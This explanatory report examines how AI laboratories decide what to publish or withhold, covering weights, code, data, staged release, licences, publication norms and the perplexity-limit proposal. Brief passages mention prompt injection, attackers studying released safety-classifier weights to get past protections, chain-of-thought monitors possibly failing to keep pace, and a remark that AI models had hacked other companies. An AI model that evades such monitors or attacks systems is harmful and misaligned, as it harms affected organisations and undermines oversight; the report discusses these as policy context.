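# Publishing or withholding frontier AI systems: algorithms, code and medical AI

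## What can an AI laboratory publish, and what does each part let others do?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models of their day, and a handful of companies build most of them. A company that builds one can describe the method in a scientific paper, release the code, let anyone download the trained model, or keep all of this private and sell access. The choice matters to other researchers, who want to check the work and build on it, to rivals, who can copy what is published, and to governments, because some of the newest models are good at breaking into computer networks. It matters even more in medicine, where a hospital may use a program on patients although nobody outside the company has examined how it works.

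Unclear terms confuse much of the debate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people call a model "open source" whether only a few of its parts can be downloaded or every part is public, and that the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which parts it includes. So it helps to identify the parts of a system first.

### The parts of a trained system

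Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training usually means repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far off its output is, and shifting each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The final numbers are called the *weights*. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for combining them can run the model without training it again.

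The *algorithm* is the method by which a system learns or runs, described so that others could in principle program it. *Pseudocode* sets out the same steps line by line in a code-like form that a computer cannot run. *Code* is the set of programs the laboratory used to prepare data and to train, run and test the model. *Hyperparameters* are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples the network processes between updates). The *training data* are the examples the model learns from. *Test results* are the finished model's scores, often on standard sets of questions known as benchmarks.

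| Part | With it, an outsider can | Without it, an outsider cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | understand the method, criticise it, borrow the idea | know how the system works, except by guessing from its behaviour |
| Pseudocode | program the steps in the right order | settle points that the prose leaves vague, unless the code is public |
| Code | see what the developers really did, look for errors, rerun the training given data and hardware | be sure that a failed rebuild is not their own mistake |
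| Hyperparameters | set up a training run as the developers did | avoid a long and costly search for settings that work |
| Training data | repeat the training, look for leaked test questions or private records | rerun the original experiment or trace a behaviour to its source |
| Weights | run, adapt and deploy the model on their own machines, and study its insides | use the model at all, except through the developer's servers |
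| Test results | compare the system with others, on the developer's word | hold the developer to a stated claim |

A written method nearly always leaves something out. When outsiders write a new program from a published description (a *reimplementation*) and get worse results than the paper reports, the fault may lie in the paper, in a step it skipped, or in their own program. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go, is the best-known test of how much other people can do with a published method.

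*Reproducibility* is the ability of independent researchers to reach the same conclusions from what the authors have shared. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate of the value of sharing on an earlier replication effort led by Odd Erik Gundersen, which reproduced 6 of 7 papers that came with both code and data, and 5 of 15 that came with data only. The sample is only 22 papers, and authors who share code may be more careful in general, so the gap may overstate the effect of sharing code. It is still plausible that sharing code makes papers easier to reproduce.

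Outsiders mostly cannot run published code that calls on libraries only the company has, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*. They can still read it, which is of some use.

Publishing training data also lets outsiders check whether a model was accidentally trained on the test questions. Some researchers have taken open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and trained them further with rewards for correct answers, and their test scores rose. But meaningless rewards turned out to raise the scores just as much. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) attribute such results to contamination, meaning that the test questions may already have been in the model's earlier training data. Nobody can check, because the developer never released that data.

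Weights let others do more in practice than any other single part. Anyone who has them can adapt the model by training it further on new examples (*fine-tuning*) and run it privately, without the developer monitoring its use. The developer cannot take the weights back. But the weights do not show how the model was made, and running them takes hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights needed at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total. Models have since grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

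Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is an example of a laboratory publishing everything it can. Ettinger and colleagues released the final weights of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), the weights saved at intermediate stages, the training data, the code for preparing data, training and testing, and the logs of the training runs. Researchers can use these to trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it probably learned from, or to continue training differently from an intermediate stage. Repeating all of the training would be expensive. The larger model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. About nine of those days went on the later stages of training, which the team ran several times to find good hyperparameters (training settings). A published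 list of the best values saves others the cost of that search. The team also released smaller samples of the data for people with less computing power. The most complete releases are not of the most capable systems. Kimi K3, for example, has almost ninety times as many parameters as Olmo 3's larger model.

### From a blog post to a full release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman argued that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a range, and identified six positions on it based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

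At the closed end, outsiders know only what the company announces, if they know that the system exists at all. The company might publish only a blog post with sample outputs, and Solaiman warns that it can pick the samples that flatter its system. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were examples of this closed end at the time. Next come two kinds of access through the developer's own servers. People can type requests into a web page, as with ChatGPT, or their programs can send requests through an interface called an API, which sometimes also allows fine-tuning. Both are *hosted access* in the broad sense, because the user gets answers while the developer keeps the code and the weights, can log what people ask, and can cut someone off. Downloadable models come next, with some parts held back (typically the training data). Fully open models, with every part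 public, are at the far end.

In the remaining position, *staged release*, the developer makes a system public in steps and watches for harm between them. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. A leak can disrupt the plan. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

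Developers now commonly publish a paper, then offer hosted access, then release the weights. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the same order as a sensible staged release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its servers early in July 2026 and published the weights and a 47-page technical report on 27 July, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. For its successor, K3.1 Pro, hosted access began on 23 October and the weights followed in early November, less than two weeks later, by the dates in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had promised the weights in advance both times. Solaiman thought that serious research into a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so pauses this short look more like a product schedule than a safety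 measure.

A developer can also give different people different access to the same model at the same time. Anthropic says on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, while the public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Solaiman treats this kind of gating as a separate choice from how much of the system to release, which seems right, since a developer can release one set of weights at two points on the range at once.

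Even when a laboratory publishes a model's files, the licence may limit what others can do with them. A research-only licence, for example, lets a university run and study a model but does not let a company build a product on it. Moonshot's licence for K3 is looser, but it still requires a business that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.

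Researchers disagree about how much licence conditions matter. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 parts of a model and sorts releases into three cumulative classes. An "Open Model" includes the network's design, the final weights and basic documentation, which is enough to use and modify the model but too little to confirm the developer's claims. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training and testing, so outsiders can check claims about performance. "Open Science" adds the data, the data-preparation code, a full research paper and the intermediate weights. A release does not qualify for any class if a required part has a restrictive licence. BLOOM, a language model built by more than a thousand volunteer researchers, does not qualify because its licence rules out certain uses, although Solaiman had placed it at the fully open end. The restrictions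 hardly matter to someone who wants to study BLOOM, but they could matter to someone who wants to build a business on it.

Few prominent releases would reach the top class. A September 2026 assessment by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that none of 16 notable releases gave the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source AI, requires (Tech.eu, *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure*, 2026). Most of what the press calls open-source AI is more accurately called "open-weight".

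### Openness and transparency

Openness means that others may use the parts of a system, while transparency means that they learn the facts about it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) makes much the same distinction, calling a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

Claude Mythos Preview combined a lot of transparency with almost no openness. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. It still published a *System Card* (2026) of more than 240 pages, with the results of safety tests and accounts of troubling things that early versions did inside the company. The transparency was selective, however. The document describes the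 training data only in a few general sentences about public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the architecture of the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Meta did the reverse with Llama 4, releasing the model's weights without a technical report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an academic scoring of what companies disclose, places Writer in the top three even though it is not among the open-weight developers.

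Someone with a model's weights can discover things about it that the developer never mentioned or never knew. But the public has to take the company's word for how many people misused the model last month and what risks the company considered before release, because examining the weights can't reveal either.

### Publication norms and who upholds them

A *publication norm* is a shared expectation about when, how and where people publish research, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers. A researcher or company that breaks one loses some standing among colleagues but is usually not fined. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divide the question of publication into what people release, when, and to whom, and then ask who should decide and by what process.

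AI researchers long had a strong norm of openness, but it was always firmer for papers than for everything behind them. Many protested when *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched as a closed-access journal, and several prominent researchers attacked OpenAI in 2019 for holding back the full GPT-2. Yet Whittlestone and Ovadya observed the same year that few laboratories regularly published runnable systems or enough detail for a straightforward replication.

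Authors, more than conferences, seem to maintain the norm of publishing code and data. Coakley and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that the share of experimental papers with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. (A link was enough for code to count as public; they did not test whether it ran.) Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists during this period, beginning with NeurIPS in 2019. If the checklists had driven the change, documentation should have improved faster afterwards, but it did so in 15 of 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The conferences were probably formalizing what their authors already did.

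Conferences and journals still have influence, since they can refuse a paper and authors cannot easily ignore that. *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, asks them to weigh possible harms in peer review, and asks research managers to do the same earlier on. Employers have more control. Google's stated policy in 2019 was to generally share research, but only after reviewing how people might abuse it, and a researcher there could not simply overrule the review. An employer may also forbid publication to protect a commercial lead, in which case the paper does not reach a conference or appear in a count like Coakley's.

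Regulators are the newest influence, and the only one that can turn a norm into law. California and the European Union now require developers of frontier models to disclose information about risks, but developers may still withhold their code and weights. The information does not always reach the public, either. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure.

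## Why have laboratories published their leading systems?

No law requires a company to publish the algorithm or the weights of its best model. Companies that have published them give reasons including scientific credit, recruitment, public benefit and safety. The reason a company gives in public may not be the one that decided it. To judge whether it was, it can help to ask which parts of the system the company would have to publish to act on that reason, and whether it would still want to publish if a rival gained from the release.

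### Scientific credit and recruitment

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described each of its famous game-playing programs in a leading scientific journal. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board, appeared in *Nature* in 2016. Its self-taught successor, AlphaGo Zero, appeared there in 2017, and AlphaZero appeared in *Science* in 2018. A journal paper gives researchers credit for being first and invites other experts to challenge the claim. In December 2017, DeepMind had posted a preliminary paper reporting that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, over 100 games. Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. For the journal version, DeepMind reported a new match of 1,000 games under conditions closer to those of a tournament, and AlphaZero won again.

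A description of the algorithm and the results was enough for both purposes. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code, so reviewers could judge the method and the match conditions but could not run the program. A rival's use of the method usually adds to the credit, since the rival will cite the paper. But the credit goes mainly to the scientists, while helping a competitor hurts the company.

Publishing can earn a company credit that helps it hire scientists. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, made this argument in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, because secrecy gives only a temporary lead, and even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He added that engineers take pride in seeing other people follow their work, and that sharing earns a company respect,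 which attracts more engineers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told investors that February that openness helps Meta hire researchers, because they want to work on open systems that many people will use. Restricting publication also seems to drive researchers away, since some left DeepMind after it tightened its rules on publishing.

Liang's claim that a company loses nothing by publishing is more plausible for one that is catching up, as DeepSeek was in 2024, than for one in the lead, because a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of revenue. Recruitment is also a weak reason for publishing the *best* system. Scientists want to show their work, but they can usually do that just as well with a paper as by releasing weights, so a laboratory can publish its less valuable ideas and still look like a good place to do science.

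### Letting others build on the work

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, was pleased to see other people use the algorithm. In the *Communications of the ACM* interview "Playing With, and Against, Computers", he gave three examples. One group used it to plan chemical syntheses, working backwards from the molecule they wanted, and did better than all previous methods. Another used it to optimise the dynamics of a quantum system, and a start-up in North Africa used it for logistics. Silver was reacting to uses that followed publication, however, and did not give them as DeepMind's reason for publishing. Credit, peer review and recruitment did not come up in the interview.

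The algorithm was the part that mattered to all three groups. AlphaZero's weights hold what it learned about chess, shogi or Go positions, which is no use to a chemist, though its code would have saved some work. The algorithm was also what mattered to people who wanted to test Silver's claims about the method. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, by Peter Doggers, reports his prediction on a podcast that a later run of the algorithm with more computing power would beat the existing AlphaZero 100–0, and that a still later version would beat that one by the same score. Silver called this a falsifiable hypothesis, and outsiders can try to falsify it only because DeepMind described the method. DeepMind also had little to lose by publishing, as it did not sell chess programs.

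Language models are products, and publishing a method for building them can help a competitor directly. Meta's research group said in *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) that it hoped to inspire others to develop its work further. The five releases included models trained by *multi-token prediction*. Language models normally learn by predicting the next word, but these learned by predicting several future words at once, which makes training more efficient. Meta licensed the models for research only, but the licence did not cover the method, which Meta had published in a paper that April. DeepSeek used a version of multi-token prediction in its V3 model at the end of that year and credited Meta's paper.

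A company that publishes an algorithm so that others can build on it has to accept that some of them will be competitors.

### Public benefit

Public benefit was one of OpenAI's founding principles. In its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI committed to providing "public goods" that would help society on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At the time, providing public goods included publishing most of its research. But the company expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

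Other parts of the charter also count against publishing everything. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society, and that it feared a race late in the development of AGI which would leave no time for safety precautions. Publishing its best methods would help rivals catch up, leaving less time for those precautions. OpenAI did say that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead, so it could accept a careful rival's gain. But publishing its methods would help careless rivals too.

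OpenAI's charter does not mention commercial advantage as a reason to publish less. Less than a year after publishing the charter, OpenAI began the staged release of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse.

It is also unclear how much of a system a company must publish to benefit the public. Most people would rather use a finished product than train a network, and hosted access gives them that, often for free. They then depend on the company, which can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. Only publishing the weights removes that dependence, and people who can't run a large model themselves still depend on the company unless another one offers to host it.

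### Meta's case for open models

Zuckerberg has made the best-known case for releasing weights, although he usually calls it "open source". In July 2024 he published a letter alongside Llama 3.1, Meta's most capable model at the time. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* (Shibu, 2024) reported that he wanted to keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies, and that a major reason for his view was Meta's experience of building its services on Apple's closed platform, where Apple sets the rules. If a competitor's closed model became the standard, Meta would be in the same position again.

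Meta therefore wanted developers to build on Llama. Developers who choose a model write tools for it, find faster ways of running it and train their own versions, and Meta can use many of these improvements. Industry analysts cited by Columbia Journalism Review described a second commercial motive. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can run AI models for customers on their own cloud services, but Meta has no such service, so it gained from an open model that other companies' clouds would host. Zuckerberg's letter also argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to its models.

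This reason applies only if the weights are released, since few developers could afford to train a large model from a description. It does not require releasing the training data or the full training code, and Meta released neither. It can also hold when rivals benefit, up to a point. Amazon and Google earned money from hosting Llama, which suited Meta. But the argument depended on Meta not selling access to its own models, and Meta later began to do so.

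In July 2025 Zuckerberg published another letter, on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that works for individuals. The letter suggested that Meta would think carefully about what to release openly, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* reports that over the following year Meta hired a new team of researchers and began to favour proprietary models it could charge for. Muse Spark, which Meta announced in April 2026, was closed, and TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* says Meta seemingly abandoned its open releases at that point.

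Releases resumed in August, with a new argument for them. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg claimed that safety comes from a balance of power. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, almost no system would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems. He answered the objection that criminals would have one too by saying that defenders will have more computing power to run the same models, and sometimes better models.

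Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that Meta should release its weights. The examples require only that everyone can use the system, and Zuckerberg plans to offer this through free versions that Meta would run for billions of people. Meta would still control the superintelligence. The argument supports releasing weights only if Meta is itself one of the concentrations of power that he worries about. That seems a fair worry, since Meta has 3.6 billion users, but he applies the point mainly to other laboratories, which he says build AI for companies and governments.

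Since then, Meta has released models that are some way behind its best. On the day of the essay it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark that can run on a personal computer. On 15 October it released a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. This was about six months after the closed original, and Meta had by then launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's claim in the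 essay that the long-term answer to cyberattacks is not to withhold capabilities. He might reply that six months is a short wait, though it may not be in a field that moves this quickly.

The licence for Muse Spark Open is further evidence of Meta's attitude to rivals. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that Meta, like Moonshot with Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Developers may run Muse Spark Open, adapt it and train smaller models on its output without paying. So Meta is happier for developers to gain from the model than for large hosting companies to do so. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit, which at least fits Liang's claim that the company loses nothing by giving models away.

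Zuckerberg did defend one practice that helps competitors, *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes his view that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. He may well believe this, but the principle helps a company that is behind more than one that is ahead, and the article also reports that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

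National competition has also become part of the case for publishing. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released good open models at low prices, and American companies have cut their prices in response, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world and asks the government to remove obstacles to this. Light rules for open models would also give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the same article. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this because it would keep the centre of open AI development in the United States.

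Critics have raised two objections to Meta's case. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked how Meta or anyone else could expect to control something far smarter than themselves, when AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used models that Meta designed. Lane's criticism seems more damaging to Meta's stated reasons, because a balance of power needs several independent suppliers, and a company that releases weights to become the standard is trying to be the main supplier.

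### Letting outsiders judge safety

Zuckerberg also argues that open systems are safer because more people can find their faults. This is true of much ordinary software, where a volunteer can find a flaw and send everyone a correction. It is less clear that this applies to neural networks. Outsiders can find bad behaviour in a model, but there is no single line to correct, and people who have already downloaded the weights may keep using the old ones. Published weights do help with some safety work, however. OpenAI has published the weights of models that check text against safety rules. Fortune (2025) gave the example that security researchers might adjust such weights to make the models resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, but warned that attackers could study the same weights to get past the protections.

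Outsiders can do much of the work of evaluating a model without its weights. OpenAI has let outside experts test its leading models since GPT-4 without publishing them, and says that such tests validate its claims about safety, guard against blind spots and build trust. Hosted access is enough for most of these tests and reveals little to rivals, but OpenAI chooses the testers. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said that it had given the model extra safety training, because others can modify an open-weight model, and that the model had met the company's own criteria for release (Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026)). Anyone with the hardware, by contrast, can now check how well that training holds up.

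Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot from numbers alone. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that AI companies normally keep as trade secrets. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well each of the company's main models since GPT-3.5 could predict text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had said it expected this kind of sharing, for the sake of common standards, to become more important.

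The measure is called *perplexity*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token before seeing it, the log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, the average of the negative logarithms. Lower is better, and a model that gave each actual token probability 1 would score 0. OpenAI measured perplexity on some of its internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

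GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual here, 0.99 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean). Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks that AI could bring rapid improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, and that methods for monitoring AI would probably not keep up.

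Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, measured partly by perplexity, and promise not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. An example of sufficient progress would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

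Of the reasons laboratories have given, this one is weakened least by the benefit to rivals, because the plan works only if rivals read the figures and publish their own. It also doesn't require publishing the algorithm, code or weights. Competitors can learn from the figures how far OpenAI has got, but not how it got there, so OpenAI gave up some advantage, but much less than if it had published a training method.

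It is unclear whether perplexity can support a common limit. Pachocki lists several problems. Laboratories test on different text, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and the score does not capture improvements made outside pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step before answering. This last problem is serious. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build much stronger models. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief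 Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he left open who would verify that a company had met the conditions for going further.

Microsoft soon followed OpenAI's example, testing its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same text with OpenAI's permission and reporting 0.819. The two results are comparable because the companies' models also divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other laboratories measure prediction per byte of text instead of per token. This would remove the effect of dividing text differently, but the laboratories would still need to use the same test text. Several safety researchers called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. Anthropic had not done so when thezvi wrote, possibly because it had recently sold shares to the public for the first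 time and securities law restricts what it can safely announce until 14 December.

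## Why do laboratories now hold back more, and how much do they still disclose?

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the large American laboratories have mostly disclosed less about how they build their best models. The perplexity scores that OpenAI and Microsoft published in November 2026 were an exception. The laboratories usually give two reasons for withholding more, competition and the risk of misuse. Competition seems to have mattered more, at least at first.

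### Google puts products before papers

In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the neural network design that OpenAI's GPT series and nearly every other language model now use. Five years later OpenAI, rather than Google, turned the design into a hugely popular product.

In early 2023, Google began letting its researchers release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to build the findings into its products. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which draws on a Washington Post report, Google acted partly out of concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. The company also changed how it evaluated its work so that papers would become products sooner.

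Google already reviewed papers for possible abuse. The new test was commercial and apparently had no deadline. If a product team used a finding at once, the paper could follow soon, but if no team used it, the authors might wait a long time.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict text, then trained further on people's ratings of its answers. It also includes many test results and a long account of risks. But it gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

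One graph shows how carefully OpenAI chose what to disclose. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the team predicted its final *loss* (its error in predicting text) from smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. They fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing power and c is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. The prediction was accurate, which is useful for other developers to know because training runs are very expensive and they want to forecast the result before paying for one. But the graph shows computing power only as a fraction of what GPT-4 used, so readers can't work out the actual amount from it.

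In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding research, although he expected this to change as models became more capable of harm. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in the past.

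Some observers suspected a legal motive too, because language models learn from huge collections of text that probably include copyrighted work. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, since keeping the data secret protects a company from both rivals and lawsuits. The legal risk was real, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, showed in 2025.

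Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for this reason. Jess Whittlestone, by then head of AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons but did not think individual companies should make such decisions alone.

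Sutskever's prediction that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise has not come true. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released strong open-weight models, and OpenAI has published the weights of some of its own. His practice of withholding details when reporting on a leading model has lasted better than his prediction. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) gave Google, Amazon, OpenAI and three other companies no points for basic model information, such as size and architecture.

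### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that vetting had become stricter and bureaucracy had increased, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead. The company also imposed a six-month *embargo*, or delay before publication, on what it considered strategic papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

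The vetting may matter more than the delay. *Gemini Above All*, ITdaily's summary of the Financial Times report, says managers also blocked some papers completely, including those with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light. They also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, so as not to look hostile. An embargo on a training technique only postpones what outsiders learn, but blocking unfavourable comparisons misleads them, because the published comparisons will favour Gemini and readers cannot know how many DeepMind dropped.

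According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community, but it did not deny that the rules had changed.

Researchers were less calm about it. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer". Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts that another could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind would no longer readily release a project as important as AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Her fear goes beyond the reported embargo, which applied to generative AI. The remark about the Transformer seems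 fairer, because that paper is the kind of work the embargo covers.

Google does not seem to have changed the embargo in 2026, but it has made other changes that affect what outsiders hear. In August it announced that it would move about 90 specialists who assess the risks of its models from DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy department. Several worried about losing their independence and access to developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said that its work would not change and that publishing research externally would remain important and have the company's support, according to the Russian-language report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

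In October a dispute began over a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that bars staff from ever criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive promised on 30 October not to enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the restriction on former employees from its terms for new hires, but existing contracts are unchanged. The clause does not apply to scientific papers as such, but it could affect what the public knows about the rules for publishing them, because the embargo came to light only when current and former scientists talked to a newspaper.

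### Why a published idea is worth more to a rival now

Unlike AlphaZero, Gemini competes for customers, and a technique that makes it cheaper or more capable is worth money to other companies that sell models.

Rivals can also adopt a published technique quickly. DeepSeek had a version of multi-token prediction in a finished model about eight months after Meta's paper on the technique. More than five years passed between the Transformer paper and ChatGPT, though ChatGPT needed much more than the Transformer. These are only two cases, but if eight months is typical, a six-month embargo extends a company's lead with an idea from about eight months to about fourteen.

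A paper is useful even to a rival that never copies it exactly. Many experiments in training large models fail, so knowing which ideas worked saves a lot of time and computing power. More people can also now act on the information. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten AI companies in August 2026, and found that hiring for such jobs had grown by 23% a year since 2022.

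Distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) makes copying even easier. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, reports that in November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

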